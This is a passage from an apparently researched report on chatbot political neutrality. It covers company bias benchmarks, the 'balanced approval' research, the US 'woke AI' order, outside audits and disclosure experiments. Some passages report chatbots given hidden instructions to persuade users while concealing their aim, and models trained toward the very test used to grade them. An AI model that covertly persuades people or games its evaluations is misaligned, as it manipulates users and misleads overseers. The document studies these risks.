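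Kim and colleagues reduced polarisation partly by making people feel colder toward their own party. If leaders need their group's loyalty to negotiate and then keep a deal, weakening that loyalty does harm as well as good. A care worker may also understand a wage bill better if she learns about it from a chatbot rather than at a union meeting, but the chatbot can't bargain with her employer.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay presents chatbots' effect on organised publics as a subject for research, and doesn't show that chatbots weaken such groups. A chatbot might equally help a small campaign write leaflets or understand a bill. Organised groups also leave people out, since many low-paid workers have no union. And if a union gives its members a wrong estimate of job losses, they will all repeat it, just as they would repeat a chatbot's mistake. But the restaurant owners' association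 has the staff to find the union's error and a strong reason to publicise it, whereas nobody on the other side sees what a chatbot tells a care worker in private.

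## Attempts to make chatbots even-handed and users harder to sway

A company can try to make its chatbot's political answers neutral, but it first has to decide what counts as neutral. People want several incompatible things from a neutral answer.

### Five ways to be neutral

Suppose a user in an imaginary country asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour. There, 60% of the public supports the increase, and most economists expect it to eliminate a small number of jobs.

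| Aim | What the chatbot does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Declines to discuss the bill | The user learns nothing about it |
| Present both sides | Makes the best case for the rise and the best case against | Equal space can hide the fact that one claim has much better support |
| Match public opinion | Backs the rise, or backs it in 60% of conversations | The answer changes with the polls and repeats popular mistakes |
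| Follow expert evidence | Predicts small job losses | Economists can't settle whether better pay is worth those losses |
| Satisfy both camps | Finds wording that supporters and opponents both approve of | A true finding may go missing because one camp dislikes it |

No answer can do all of this. A chatbot that backs the rise because most people do has taken a side, and one that predicts job losses may annoy supporters who expect none. Even refusing can be partisan, as when a chatbot writes a speech for the rise but declines to write one against it.

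The most workable answer probably combines two of the aims, following the evidence on how many jobs would be lost to the rise and presenting both sides on whether the higher pay justifies the losses. False balance becomes a problem when a chatbot treats the factual question like the moral one. If a campaigner claims, with no study in support, that the rise would close half of all restaurants, a chatbot that gives the claim its own paragraph beside the economists' estimate leaves the user worse informed.

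*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares Wikipedia with xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, takes rules from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, such as presenting significant viewpoints in proportion and not exaggerating fringe ones. Applying these rules still requires someone to decide which views are fringe. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible, partly because a moderate opinion is also a political position, and that developers can only approximate it.

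### How companies test their own chatbots

OpenAI published its test of political bias in October 2025. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded five ways, from angry liberal to angry conservative. Another OpenAI model grades the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a good reason.

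GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of the older models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. The models were least objective when answering angry questions, and angry liberal questions had a larger effect than angry conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any sign of political bias, but most answers have nothing to do with politics. If 5% were political, roughly the share in American conversations with Claude, up to 0.2% of those could be biased under OpenAI's estimate. That is still far below the rate found by outside testers, who saw a mild left lean in most of GPT-5.5's answers, so OpenAI's grader must use a narrower definition of bias. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, although a chatbot's choice of sources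 can tilt an answer.

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a test that used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request to argue for Democratic health policy and a request to argue for Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model being tested had helped both sides equally well.

On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The conditions differed, because Anthropic ran the Claude models with their usual system prompt but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

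A high score doesn't rule out a political tilt. Most of the requests tell the model which side to write about, so a model could argue equally well for both parties on request and still favour one when a user asks which policy is better. A model can also pass without mentioning the other side. Opus 4.1 mentioned the other side more often than any other model, in 46% of its answers.

Later Claude models have scored higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Much of the gain came from fairer handling of requests for funny stories that argue a political position. By October, Anthropic was reporting 99% for three newer models, according to The Stochastic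 Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). Scores that high leave almost no room for the test to show further improvement.

### Marking their own homework

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, who criticises a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A company's model may grade answers that resemble its own too leniently. Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and GPT-5's grades matched Claude's 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

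This makes simple favouritism unlikely, but the two graders could still misjudge balance in the same way because they learned from similar text. They did disagree about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

A harder problem to fix is that Anthropic trains Claude toward much the same idea of even-handedness that it then tests. Claude's score can rise without any improvement in what the test leaves out. Gasser et al. (2026) argue more generally in *AI's Measurement Trap* that measuring an AI system shapes it, so the tests themselves need continuous scrutiny.

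Outsiders can at least examine Anthropic's test, because the company published the requests and the grading instructions. *Clash of Languages* (2026) used the same grading scheme and found that a model's neutrality depends on the language of the request. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, ran its own small test with 36 pairs of requests and a judge from outside Anthropic. Two Claude models passed 34 to 36 of them. Thirty-six pairs are far too few to check a figure of 99%, because a model that was even-handed on 95% of pairs would still get a perfect score about one time in six.

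### Answers that both camps approve of

None of these company tests measures what the public thinks of the answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the neutral answer as the one that people on opposite sides of an issue approve of as much as possible and about equally.

The definition has two parts because equality alone isn't enough. Suppose supporters and opponents of a wage rise give a two-sided answer scores of 0.68 and 0.69, and a vague one 0.60 and 0.61. The gap is the same, but both camps prefer the two-sided answer. The researchers therefore first discard any answer that another one beats with one camp at no cost to its score with the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one on it with the smallest gap:

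gap = |approval from one side − approval from the other side|

Stray and colleagues found ten Reddit posts on each of 20 disputed American issues, from neutral questions to heated ones. They collected eight answers to every post. Five came from leading models with minimal instructions. For the other three, GPT-5.4 wrote one answer for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and rated one anonymous answer on each.

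| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Share of issues where it was the most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
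| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

A score of 0.5 means people neither agreed nor disagreed with "I approve of this AI response", and 0.75 means they agreed. Both camps therefore mildly approved of the balanced answer. Grok's default answers were just as even on average, but both camps liked them less.

Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. Answers on school vouchers and the protection of hate speech reached 0.70, while it was harder to satisfy both sides on abortion and health care. People rated the balanced answer only about 0.06 lower than one written for their own side, which suggests that a company could adopt it without driving away partisans. The drop was much larger on a few issues, including abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%, and moving police funding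 to social services, where liberals' approval fell by 14%.

Some people who disliked balanced answers complained of false balance. One wrote that there is "no place for school vouchers, period" and that the other perspective was wrong. Whether to fund vouchers is partly a question of values, so a complaint like this doesn't show that the chatbot distorted any facts.

Approval doesn't show that an answer is accurate. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and deliberately left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They suspect that having to satisfy opposing sides would discourage false claims, but they haven't tested this, and opposing sides can share a false belief. The same model wrote every balanced answer in the same short format, so the format may explain some of the answers' success.

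If the large chatbots all answered this way, café owners and care workers would read the same two paragraphs about a wage bill, which would work against fragmentation. Both groups would also get any error in those paragraphs. Stray and colleagues think the public needs a number of widely trusted neutral chatbots, but they also see a legitimate place for others that argue a cause.

### When the government defines neutrality

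In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them.

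In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors comply largely by supplying documents, such as usage policies and descriptions of their models, and there is no official bias score they must reach.

The order doesn't apply to the chatbots that the public uses, but companies tend to build them on the same models as the ones it does cover. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies have responded by using neutrality tests to tune their models. Fortune (2025) also linked Anthropic's publication of its test to the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

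The main objection is that a government that defines neutrality can introduce its own tilt. The only dogma the order names is DEI, which Republicans oppose and many Democrats support, and which is among the 20 issues on which Stray and colleagues found the country divided. If a company kept a contract by making its model reluctant to argue for DEI, it would be moving the model to the right in the name of neutrality. A later president could name a different dogma and push the other way. Either change could reach users of every large chatbot at once, which no single company could do.

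Andrew Hall, who ran the study of how Americans perceive chatbots' slant, objected in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration hadn't explained how to measure ideological bias or avoid sliding into censorship. Stanford GSB reports that he has suggested policymakers start with user ratings. The order's defenders can reply that any customer may specify what it buys, and that partisan models remain legal. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* calls the guidance a reasonable start but says that government shouldn't judge particular answers, and that evaluators should be independent of both the state and the AI companies. Forum AI works in AI evaluation, so it would benefit from that arrangement.

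China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require AI content to uphold "core socialist values". The European Union regulates disclosure instead. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. A separate EU regulation makes political advertisers label their advertisements and name the sponsor, but it doesn't govern chatbots.

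### Audits from outside

Some protections would work even if nobody agreed on what "neutral" means. Outside auditors can repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions and publish any changes in the answers over time or differences between users. This can change the answers, the first step in the chain, but only if publicity or customers push the company to respond.

In an audit before the 2026 midterms, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Both often went against local opinion, with GPT picking the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok picking the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

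Convovo also recorded the models' searches, which OpenAI's test had left out. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's results, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. An earlier Grok model had scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, so a model can apparently help both sides on request and still strongly favor one when a user demands a choice.

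OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection has some merit, since the Princeton audit used people's own accounts and found very few outright endorsements. A good audit therefore has to use both real accounts and developer interfaces. It also has to vary who seems to be asking, because chatbots mirror their users. The wording, language and answer format have to vary too, because Debevc and colleagues found that these could noticeably shift a model's score. Audits also have to be repeated, because an owner can rewrite a system prompt overnight, as happened with Grok.

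Little of this happens regularly. Gasser et al. note that models are rarely evaluated once they are in use, and participants in the Stanford HAI workshop called for legal protection for outside testers. There is no direct evidence yet that audits make chatbots fairer.

### Several assistants instead of one

People could also consult several chatbots that differ. This protects against convergence, because people who get an answer with an error or a slant can compare it with others. In the example of the 1,001 voters, three chatbots with independent errors did much less damage than a single chatbot shared by everyone.

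Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, propose showing answers from several personas side by side on one screen. A user who asked about the wage bill might see answers from an employer, a union organiser and an economist, and would have to compare their reasons instead of accepting a single finished answer. Showing the personas together could also limit fragmentation, because a café owner who could choose only one might well choose the employer.

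However, the personas normally run on the same underlying model, so they can disagree about whether the job losses are acceptable while all repeating the same wrong estimate of how many there will be. Chatbots from different companies are more independent, but many lean the same way. Ghosh and colleagues also cite research in which models drifted noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight exchanges.

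This idea has the least evidence of the four. Nobody has shown that users would read three answers when one is available. Ghosh and colleagues reviewed existing research and ran no experiment, and they point out that most work on pluralistic AI relies on automated scores or expert judgements rather than on people using the product.

### Disclosing a chatbot's purpose

Disclosures and warnings are meant to weaken the influence of a chatbot's answers without changing the answers themselves. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what a disclosure has to contain. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some saw no disclosure, some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and some saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal.

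| What people saw | Shift toward the chatbot's side, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made practically no difference, even though 98% of people remembered it afterwards. They already knew what they were talking to, even without a label. The EU's new rule may be useful elsewhere, for example when people can't tell who wrote a post, but on this evidence it does little to protect someone who has knowingly opened a chatbot.

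Revealing the purpose halved the effect and made participants more critical of the campaign and more willing to see it punished. A company that wanted to persuade people secretly would therefore have good reason to hide the instructions it gives its chatbot, especially since users in the eight-week trial barely noticed the quiet persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because a campaign could otherwise misstate its purpose.

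Anthropic already publishes Claude's system prompt, and xAI has promised to do the same for Grok. Publishing the prompts helps journalists and researchers more than ordinary users, few of whom will look them up. The participants in the experiment, by contrast, saw the instructions just before the conversation. A published prompt also can't reveal a tilt that comes from training.

### Brief warnings

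A school, an election office or a newspaper could warn users without the company's cooperation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short text explaining that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their minds about housing policy in one experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the other.

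Across both experiments, the warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. People apparently don't need to know a chatbot's exact aim to become harder to sway, but they do need a reason to think it might have one, which the "AI-generated" label didn't give them.

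The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, by contrast, telling people that ChatGPT favoured the other party made them trust AI less. A general warning may therefore be safer than a partisan one.

It could still share the partisan warning's other drawback of protecting mistaken beliefs from correction. Orchinik and Rand haven't tested this. They say future work should help people become more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything. They also measured attitudes right after the conversation, in people who had read the warning just before it. Someone who sees the same notice above every chat for a year may stop reading it, and most of those chats will be with a chatbot that has no instructions to persuade anyone.
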